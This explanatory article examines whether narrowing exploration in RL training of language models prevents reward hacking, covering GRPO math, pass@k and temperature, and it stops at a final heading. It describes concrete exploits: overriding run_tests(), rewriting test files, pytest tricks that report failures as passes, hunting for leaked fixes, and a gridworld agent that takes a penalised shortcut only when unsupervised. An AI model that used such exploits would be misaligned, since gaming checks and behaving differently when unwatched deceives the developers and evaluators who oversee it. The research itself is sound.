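# Restraining exploration to prevent reward hacking, and what it costs in capability

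## Exploration and reward exploits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces a response, a scoring procedure assigns the response a number, called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of language models usually apply it after pre-training on large bodies of text and fine-tuning on example answers. It suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing a good one, such as solving a math problem with a known result or writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

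Training can raise the reward without improving the work, because the reward only stands in for what the developer wants. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

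Exploration here means sampling responses other than the ones the model currently favours. This is how training leads to both better ways of solving a problem and reward exploits like the boat's small circle.

### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Together, these distributions make up the model's policy. A rollout is one complete response, and in most setups the model receives a reward only at the end of it.

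Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one of the two dominant algorithms for this kind of training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in open models, introduced it. The older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response should score. GRPO instead samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

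One example is the coding environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each training step samples 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems, 256 in all.

The verifier, the automatic check that decides the reward, then scores the responses. Here it is a program that extracts the Python code from each response and runs unit tests on it. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that passes every test earns a further 3.0. In other setups, the verifier may be an answer matcher or a second language model acting as judge.

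Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than its group. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ,

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 programs for one problem compile and two of them pass. Those two receive a reward of 3.5 each and the other fourteen receive 0.5, so the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.99. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failing one about −0.38. These advantages depend only on how rare success was within the group, so a bonus of 30 for passing would give the same two numbers. If eight of the sixteen had passed, each passing program would have had an advantage of only 1.

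Finally, the update changes the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage because the reward carries no information about which tokens mattered, so a crucial line and a pointless comment in the same passing program are reinforced equally. Clipping and a KL penalty limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has shifted by more than a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent, from its value when the model sampled the rollouts. The KL penalty discourages moving the model's response distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the starting model. The next step begins with new rollouts from the updated model.

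Under this formula, if all sixteen rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training models to solve math problems with tools, add a small constant to the denominator.) Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that a fully deterministic policy produces the same rollout every time, which leaves only the KL penalty in the GRPO objective. Different rollouts also give no learning signal if they earn the same reward, as when sixteen different programs all compile but are all wrong.

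These empty groups are common enough to be a problem in practice. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and discards the rest. Adding this filter, the last of several changes, raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it needs some variety in the samples.

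### Proxy reward, true reward and exploits

The proxy reward is the reward the verifier gives, while the true reward reflects what the designers wanted to reward. Designers use a proxy because the true reward is hard to compute in most real tasks. Researchers therefore build small environments where both are available.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward, which the model never receives during training, is 1 if the expression reaches the original target under the original rules. A rollout counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The model can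 produce such a rollout by rewriting the test so that it always returns True, or by changing the target to a number it already knows how to make.

In Wong and colleagues' environment, the loophole is the name of the function that evaluates the solution, run_tests(), which the prompt mentions. If the response defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. A body containing only `pass` is enough. During training the researchers also saw versions that printed the test cases without checking them, and versions that checked only the easy examples from the problem statement. Each version receives a reward of 3.0, the same as an honest solution.

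An exploit is a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. Some borderline rollouts overwrite run_tests() but also contain a program that would have passed the real tests. These satisfy the true reward, so they are not exploits under this definition. Others overwrite the function but fail even their own version of the tests. The verifier rejects these, and Wong and colleagues classify them as attempted hacks.

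Hack share is the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits. If the verifier accepts 60 of the 256 rollouts in a step and 15 of those are exploits, the hack share is 25 per cent. Dividing by all 256 rollouts would give about 6 per cent, which understates the exploits' share of what the update reinforces. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked when exploits outnumber correct responses, which is roughly a hack share above one half.

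Exploit onset is the training step at which exploits begin to spread, and papers use different thresholds to identify it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) test the model every ten steps and date the onset to the first of two consecutive tests at which one type of exploit is at least five percentage points above its starting rate. Their verifiers are language models, some of which accept a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, so an exploit need not involve tampering with code.

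During reward hacking, the proxy reward keeps rising over a training run while the true reward stalls or falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. Their survey groups test rewriting with padding an answer because the judge prefers long ones. Padding exploits the judge's preference for length, while rewriting a test removes the judge altogether, but both involve a gap between proxy and true reward.

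### Measuring how widely a model samples

Policy entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token *v* has probability *p*(*v*),

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms and only four possible tokens:

- probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 give *H* ≈ 1.39, the maximum for four options;
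- probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give *H* ≈ 0.17.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines entropy with the same formula, applied to complete responses instead of tokens. Entropy often falls quickly during training, and a fast fall that leaves the rollouts nearly identical is called entropy collapse. The formula doesn't include the reward, so entropy is equally low whether the model is confident about a correct solution or equally confident about a rewritten test.

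A second measure, pass@k, asks what the model can do in several tries. It is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct, and it became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex models. For a single problem on which each independent sample succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The Codex paper shows three problems on which one sample passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With sixteen samples, the probability that at least one passes rises to practically 1, about 0.95 and about 0.08. So pass@1 describes what the model usually does, while pass@k at large *k* describes what it can find in many tries. Training can raise pass@1 by making the model more likely to give answers it already finds occasionally, without adding to what it could find in many tries.

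In practice *p* is unknown, and putting an estimate into the formula gives a biased result. The Codex paper instead draws *n* samples, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates the probability that *k* of those samples, chosen at random, include at least one correct one. This requires at least *k* samples, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator can use fewer.

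The label "pass@k" is not always used strictly. Wong and colleagues keep only problems with a pass@16 below 100 per cent and then report an average of 20 per cent, using sixteen samples per problem. That makes sense only if their figure is the share of the sixteen samples that pass. Any pass@k score also depends on the check used to decide which answers are correct, and if the model can pass that check without solving the problem, the score includes exploits.

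### Settings that widen or narrow exploration

A developer has several ways to make sampling broader or narrower.

- Sampling temperature rescales the token distribution before each draw; a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, at the risk of nonsense, and a low one, as *Let it Calm* (2025) puts it, limits the discovery of novel solutions.
- An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective that rewards higher policy entropy; according to Yang and colleagues, too small a bonus fails to prevent collapse and too large a one makes the output excessively random.
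- Group size is the number of rollouts per prompt, from 8 in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues to 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and *BroRL* (2025) increases it well beyond the usual range to get more varied rollouts for each prompt.
- Clipping holds back rare tokens most, because a limit of 20 per cent lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 while a token at 0.9 has all the room it needs; *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopts the same device to keep exploration broad.
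- A strong KL penalty keeps sampling close to what the starting model already did, and *AgentMath* leaves the penalty out expressly to help exploration.
- Length of training sets the total number of draws, about 102,000 rollouts over the 400 steps used by Wong and colleagues, so a longer run gives a rare response more chances to appear, although the policy has often narrowed by then.

These settings interact. A group of sixty-four samples drawn at a very low temperature may contain sixty-four copies of one answer, and a high temperature late in training acts on a distribution that earlier updates have sharpened.

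General restraint means using any such setting to narrow exploration, regardless of whether a response is an exploit or a solution. The developer chooses this restraint, whereas in what Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking, the model strategically alters its own exploration to influence what training does to it.

General restraint is appealing because a model that produces exploits less often gives each training update fewer of them to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues calculate how often an exploit is rewarded in a training step by multiplying the number of rollouts, the rate at which the model produces the exploit, and the probability that the verifier accepts it. With 256 rollouts, an exploit that appears in one of every hundred responses and gets past the verifier half the time is rewarded 1.28 times per step on average.

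The same multiplication applies to a rare correct solution. If one rollout in a group of sixteen solves a hard problem, another rewrites the tests, and the remaining fourteen compile but fail, both successes get the advantage of +2.65 from the earlier example. A lower temperature or a tighter clip might have kept the rewritten test out of the group, but it might equally have kept out the correct solution. Whether restraint is a good defence against reward hacking depends on how much it reduces exploits and correct solutions, and on whether a developer can reduce exploits without also reducing correct solutions.

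## The case for restraint: an exploit must be sampled before it can be learned

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model has produced it and the verifier has accepted it. The argument for general restraint builds on this fact and has four premises:

1. Training reinforces only the responses that the model samples.
2. Narrower sampling makes exploits rarer, or makes them appear later.
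3. Delaying an exploit is worth something, even if it would appear eventually.
4. The capability lost to narrower sampling is worth less than the harm avoided.

If all four are true, a developer should narrow exploration. Later sections test whether restraint delays exploits (premise 2) and how much it reduces capability (premise 4). Premises 1 and 3, which come first, depend on how often a model produces an exploit to begin with and how fast the exploit then spreads.

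### How long a rare exploit goes unsampled

Suppose each rollout contains a particular exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *N* rollouts contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ

which is the pass@k formula with an exploit in place of a correct answer. The LeetCode runs of Wong and colleagues, with 256 rollouts a step for 400 steps, give *N* = 102,400.

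| Probability per rollout | Chance of at least one in 102,400 rollouts | Chance in a run ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% | 10% |

The chance that an exploit appears during a run depends only on the product of *p* and *N*. A setting that makes an exploit ten times rarer cuts that chance from 64 to 10 per cent, but a run ten times longer raises it back to 64 per cent. Making an exploit rarer therefore only delays it, unless the run ends first or the developer repairs the environment in the meantime. The risk also grows with the number of loopholes. If a verifier has twenty, each with a probability of one in a million per rollout, the chance that at least one turns up in 102,400 rollouts is 87 per cent.

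An exploit's starting probability affects both when it first appears and whether it then becomes common. An exploit that is the only success in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size, but one update may not raise its probability much. If the update raises it by a fifth, from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000, the model will produce another 83,000 rollouts, on average, before the exploit appears again. An exploit that starts at 1 in 100 appears two or three times in every step, so the increases in its probability compound quickly.

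The calculation assumes *p* stays fixed, but it changes during real training. Training can lower an exploit's probability by rewarding honest solutions, or raise it by rewarding a similar trick.

### Models that did not find the exploit

In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file, the prompt prints that file in full, so the exploit is in plain view. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on the puzzle with GRPO. They sampled eight rollouts per problem over five passes through 4,000 problems, or up to 160,000 rollouts per model. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six models got better at the puzzle.

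The researchers then changed what the models had seen before reinforcement learning. They collected 16,000 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. When o4-mini couldn't find a valid expression, it sometimes rewrote the check or returned a fixed "True", though nobody had asked it to cheat. These exploits made up about 1.2 per cent of the filtered set, or fewer than 200 examples.

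Fine-tuning on this set left the models' hacking rate close to zero, so an evaluation at that point would have found little wrong. Once reinforcement learning began, most of the larger models started to hack within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 96 per cent. Without the exploits in the fine-tuning data, the same training left that model's hacking rate near zero, so the examples were probably the cause. The Qwen2.5-7B trained on the exploits also hacked the way o4-mini had, by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit without examples, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

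Not every model responded. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, remained below 20 per cent. To test whether small models merely needed a higher proportion of exploits, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 examples, with 5, 10 or 20 per cent exploits, and trained three small models on each.

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% and 20% exploits |
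|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% hacking, reached most slowly | about 80% hacking, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | levels off near 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | levels off near 19% | about 45–52% |

The 5 per cent set contains only 100 exploits, fewer than the original data, yet it raised Llama-3.2-3B from under 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. The share of exploits in the data seems to matter more than their number, at least for models of this size. In all three models, the rise was also slowest with the 5 per cent set. Models that start out more inclined to exploit do so earlier, as the sampling argument predicts.

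EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into the same bottleneck when it tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier shows which accepted programs really work. Some exploits are as simple as inserting a particular string in a comment, and every problem description contains a disguised hint. The team mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the mix of exploits, the training settings, and whether the models got one attempt per problem or several with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

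In the training run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap also overstates the hacking, because many of the programs behind it were honest but buggy attempts that weak tests let through. The prompt made the difference without teaching the models any new programming. They could find at least some of the exploits but seldom tried unprompted. The sampling argument applies whether a model lacks the knowledge or the inclination, because either one keeps *p* low. But inclination is easier to change by accident, such as by including a careless sentence in a prompt.

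Discovery times also vary when the loophole is a bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, an environment in which a language model scores each response and a second judge adds a fixed bonus if the response has an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four such features on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model took up the feature while the quality of its answers stalled or fell, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The other two runs never hacked, and the researchers suggest that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those domains for the model to find in time.

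Rarity only partly explains when an exploit is learned. In the instruction-following runs, rewarded words took hold at step 116, a rewarded format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. That order matched how strongly each feature correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps. When training rewards good answers, it also makes the features that tend to accompany them more likely, so ordinary progress on the task can make an exploit more common. Six runs are few for a correlation, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make some exploits appear sooner than a calculation with a fixed *p* predicts.

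### Experiments that supply the exploit

Slow discovery of exploits delays research on what happens afterward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how else a model changes once it has learned to hack. To avoid waiting for the model to find exploits, they gave it knowledge of them beforehand, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents that discussed them.

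Researchers at Meta and Duke University followed both designs with four open models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used hard competitive-programming problems and three exploits of pytest, a common Python testing tool:

- ending the program with a success code before any test can fail;
- returning an object that counts as equal to everything;
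- adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

With these exploits in the prompt, 500 steps of GRPO produced hacking in all four models. The share of programs that passed the leaky tests rose, while the share that passed a strict check stayed near zero. Telling the models not to hack delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it.

In the document version, the models were trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents and then went through ordinary instruction tuning, from which the researchers had removed any conversation that mentioned the exploits. The prompt during reinforcement learning did not mention them either. The documents described the exploits as misaligned behaviour, but they also taught the models that the exploits existed, and all four models still came to hack.

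Besides speed, Hu and colleagues had another reason for this design. The ordinary training data of coding models may well include descriptions of testing tools, and the documents stand in for that exposure. As controls, they also prepared versions of two of the four models with reinforcement learning but no documents, and versions with documents but no reinforcement learning. Both kinds rarely passed even the leaky tests. On problems this hard, the models without documents had found neither the solution nor the exploit, so training had little to reinforce.

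These designs show that reinforcement learning will amplify an exploit once a model knows of it, but because they remove the discovery step, they can't measure how long an unprepared model would take to find one.

### Gains for behaviour the model never sampled

Even in reinforcement learning, the premise that training reinforces only what the model samples is too strong if taken literally. Only sampled rollouts receive a reward, but every response comes from the same weights, so an update that makes one response more likely changes the probability of many others.

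Khalifa and colleagues measured such a spillover by training models on Countdown-Code and then testing them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from 4 per cent in the original model to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. On HumanEval the models cheated by writing the expected answers into the program, whereas on Countdown-Code they had overridden the check. Fine-tuning could account for part of the rise, but Qwen3-8B was still at 3 per cent after fine-tuning and reached 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning. The exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the change, because a language model did the counting and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

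Models differ in how often they go on to use types of exploit they weren't trained on. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. Without being asked to hack, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 25 per cent of the new cases, while Qwen3-32B exploited under 5 per cent.

Keeping a difficult exploit out of the samples may not be enough. If training rewards an easy exploit, the difficult one may become more likely before the model has ever produced it. Restraint would also have to keep out the easy exploits, which the model is most likely to sample.

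### Models that already know how to cheat

Most of the experiments that show a bottleneck used small open models that rarely produced an exploit on their own. A model that already knows the exploit and is inclined to use it needs little exploration to find it. Tests published in 2026 suggest that many frontier models are like this without further training.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine current coding models on 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM code bases, with three runs per task. Gui had blocked the network and removed later changes from each project's history, so the official fix was unavailable. Nearly every model looked for it anyway, searching the version-control system's raw storage for leftover changes and scanning the disk for a newer copy of the source. Models made at least one attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only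 flagged commands were queries about installed software on a task where such queries were a normal part of the work.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in earlier training environments that leaked their answers, but could not check this without access to the models' training. Gui also selected tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, and an engineer might innocently type some of the commands the study counts, such as listing the system's libraries. The study is therefore better evidence that the models are inclined to cheat than of how often cheating succeeds.

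Other evaluators have found the same tendency. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute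 (MIRI), reports that agents sometimes cheat while citing in their reasoning the instruction that forbids it.

The lowest recent figure for exploit attempts comes from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects. Its reviewers read all 2,912 trials by fourteen models and found that 38 of them (1.3 per cent) contained an exploit attempt. For the worst model, the rate was 5.3 per cent. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Only eight attempts of any kind earned any reward, and the reviewers then set those scores to zero. These results suggest that a well-built grader makes a large difference.

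Even these rates, though, are high enough that a training run would probably sample an exploit many times. If 1.3 per cent of rollouts contained an attempt, a training step of 256 rollouts would include about three. Eight rewarded attempts in 2,912 rollouts is about 0.7 per step, or 280 over a 400-step run. If restraint made all attempts, rewarded or not, a thousand times rarer, the run would still have a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one. Rates from one benchmark won't carry over exactly to another developer's training environment, but they would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude for discovery to become the bottleneck again.

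Earlier reinforcement learning may partly explain why these rates are so high. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models built on the same foundation: DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives their exploit rates on that benchmark as 0.6 per cent for V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. The benchmark paper calls this strong evidence about reinforcement learning, and the survey calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" is more accurate, because a single pair of models can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences in how DeepSeek prepared them. The lower rate matters just as much for restraint, because even at 0.6 per cent, a step of 256 rollouts would already contain one or two exploits.

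The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Reinforcement learning can't reward an exploit that the model never tries. This may protect an unprepared model for a whole run if the loophole is specific to a new environment, but it gives little protection against familiar tricks such as editing tests or searching for leaked answers.

### What a delay buys

If a run ends before the exploit appears, the model doesn't learn it, but the loophole remains for later runs. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a run of 102,400 rollouts and a 40 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of five such runs. Developers also train models on other models' output, and a model's own restraint doesn't protect it from exploits in its fine-tuning data, which is where o4-mini's came from.

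Delay is worth more if the developer repairs the environment in the meantime, and repairs can work very well. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a generator trained with a reward that favoured crystals with low predicted energy. During training, it drifted towards single-element structures, which scored well but were not useful discoveries. In one run, these made up 53.5 per cent of the structures that passed the benchmark's checks. After the researchers added a penalty for every single-element structure, the share was 0.4 per cent.

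The same work shows that a developer may get little warning. A second version of the generator, trained on about twenty times as much data, produced no such passing structures in 1,000 samples before reinforcement learning and 104 per 1,000 after it. A thousand samples are too few to rule out a rare exploit. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be absent from 99 out of 100 such checks, but would more likely than not appear during a run of 102,400 rollouts.

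Nor does a late start mean a slow spread. In the CHERRL runs of Wang and colleagues, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 per cent in the 100 steps after onset, whether onset came early or late. The one exception was the required format, which Qwen3-4B found hard to produce: when told to use it, the model managed only 66 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent or more for the other features. A developer who waits for the exploit to show itself may have about 100 steps in which to stop the run and make a repair. (Delay might also help if the model learns the intended task in the meantime, since an exploit earns no advantage in a group where every rollout already passes.)

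Most of a delay's value therefore lies in the period before onset, when the developer has to find the loophole before the model in training does. In EleutherAI's experiments, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, after fine-tuning on 13 exploit types, each found about 35 per cent of 13 unfamiliar types when prompted to look for them. A developer could give the same instruction to a separate copy of the model, keep its rollouts out of training, and close the loopholes it finds, though at that rate the search would miss about two exploits in three.

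## Sampling less widely: does it delay exploits?

For sampling temperature, part of the answer is arithmetic. At each token the model computes a score for every option, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Sampling at temperature *T* divides every logit by *T* before the conversion, a formula that *Let it Calm* gives in full. When there are only two options, the division raises the odds to the power 1/*T*:

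odds at temperature *T* = (odds at temperature 1)¹ᐟᵀ

At *T* = 0.8 the exponent is 1.25. A choice with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, which become about 1 to 5,600. A response that needs three such choices becomes about 180 times rarer. Choices the model already favours become more common.

| What the response needs | *T* = 1.0 | *T* = 0.8 | *T* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 100,000 |
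| Two such choices | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Three such choices | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 180 billion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| One choice at 90% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Three such choices | 73% | 83% | 93% |

In a run of 102,400 rollouts, like those of Wong and colleagues, an exploit that needs one unusual choice would appear about 100 times at temperature 1 and about 18 times at 0.8. An exploit that needs two would have a 10 per cent chance of appearing at temperature 1 and a 0.3 per cent chance at 0.8. One that needs three would almost certainly not appear at either setting. So a modest cut in temperature matters most for exploits of middling rarity.

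The formula doesn't include reward, so a correct solution that needs two unusual steps becomes rarer by exactly the same factor. Real choices also involve more than two options. Lowering the temperature mainly reduces the chance of sampling other tokens when the model strongly favours one. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand tokens, each has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at any temperature.

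Halving the group size, the number of rollouts per prompt, halves the chances to sample a rare success and also weakens the update when one occurs. A lone success in a group of *G* gets an advantage of √(*G* − 1), which is 3.87 for sixteen rollouts, 2.65 for eight and 1.73 for four. Smaller groups should therefore slow the discovery and early growth of both exploits and rare honest solutions.

### Evidence that rarer exploits take hold later

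Lyu and colleagues varied how often the model produces an exploit, which temperature affects, but did not vary temperature itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. Without intervention, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 patterns known to fool such judges. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, with each pattern making up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and then ran 300 steps of GRPO.

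An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these fine-tuned models. Across those 12, halving the exploit's expected number of rewards per step at the start roughly doubled the number of steps before it took hold. No pattern that began below about 1.9 expected rewards per step took hold in the main runs. In a check with the original model and a highly vulnerable judge, only 5 of 76,800 responses matched a pattern, and no exploit spread.

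If temperature works through the same quantity, lowering it should delay rare exploits considerably. Suppose an exploit depends on one choice that the model makes 1 time in 1,000, and would normally become established at step 100. At temperature 0.8, the model would produce it 5.6 times less often, so the expected onset would be near step 560, after a 300-step run has ended.

But one exploit can also help another take hold. Lyu and colleagues ran further experiments with only two patterns in the fine-tuning data. In three of them, a pattern that began below the 1.9 threshold took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the other and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, so it still gained an advantage in groups where the first was already widespread. Restraint that holds back a rare exploit may therefore fail once a more common one is established.

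A lower temperature also removes rare honest successes, so an exploit that is still sampled may be reinforced more strongly, with fewer other successes in its group. Lyu and colleagues saw exploits spread only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group and got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones. Stronger reinforcement would offset some of the delay, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

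### Gridworlds where the model tries the exploit first

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from tasks in which the exploit isn't rare. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of nine small test environments, into text. The model sees a grid of characters, with its own position marked "A", and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. The prompt includes nothing about the goal or the rewards. The observed reward serves as the proxy, and a hidden reward serves as the true one.

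Two of the environments contain exploits that the researchers followed through training:

- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalised tile. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. The designers want it to take the long way round in either case.
- In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward tracks progress around the circuit. Stepping onto one arrow and back again, over and over, earns observed reward without completing a lap.

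Some large models used these exploits with no training on the task. In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini moved between the same two cells from step 36 onward, even after its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to and earned a hidden reward of 48. Explicitly telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from about −9 to 22, less than half the Thinking model's, so the missing instructions explain only part of the failure.

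Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with four rollouts per group. Before training, all four models were near the minimum score and showed no gap like the one that appeared later.

| Environment and model | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
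| Absent Supervisor, 14B | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | about 22 | near 0 |

The third 7B run in Absent Supervisor stalled, and the 14B runs ended before they fully converged because the budget was limited. The two smallest models showed the same pattern as the larger ones, with a hidden reward near zero in Absent Supervisor.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to too little exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward. GRPO reinforced that move because it beat more erratic attempts, and the models settled on it before they had tried the alternative. Adding capacity did not fix this, nor did showing the model its last ten moves instead of two, or using GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps.

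They also tried to widen exploration directly, with a prompt that encouraged the model to visit unknown areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model's behaviour was more varied at first, but once it found the shortcut it converged on the same policy as it had without the prompt, only later. Here broader exploration delayed the exploit, the reverse of what premise 2 predicts.

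An entropy bonus helped even less. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models reached the same exploits as without it. At 0.1, training broke down and the output became incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the bonus adding variety token by token, whereas a different route needs many consistent moves in a row. If a detour takes six moves and the model makes each one 10 per cent of the time, it completes the detour once in a million attempts. A bonus that doubled each chance would raise the rate to about 1 in 16,000, but it would also make every other move, and every word of the reasoning, more random.

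Too little exploration explains some of these results better than others. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the long way round whenever the supervisor is away, so a model that sampled both would still learn the shortcut. The 14B model had probably sampled both. Its observed reward of about 40 is close to the maximum, which would be hard to reach while taking penalties in the supervised episodes. It had apparently learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. More exploration would not have corrected this, because the observed reward favoured the exploit.

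Boat Race is closer to a real failure of exploration. Laps by Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about 24, slightly more than the 22 from shuttling back and forth. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, even this small difference can favour laps if the model completes them cleanly. But a clumsy first lap would score worse than practised shuttling. The clearest case is Island Navigation, another gridworld, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode quickly and avoided the penalty for each further step. One of the 14B runs instead found the goal and scored close to the maximum. Since the reward was sound, the others did badly only because they hadn't found the better policy.

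### Obvious exploits and rare ones

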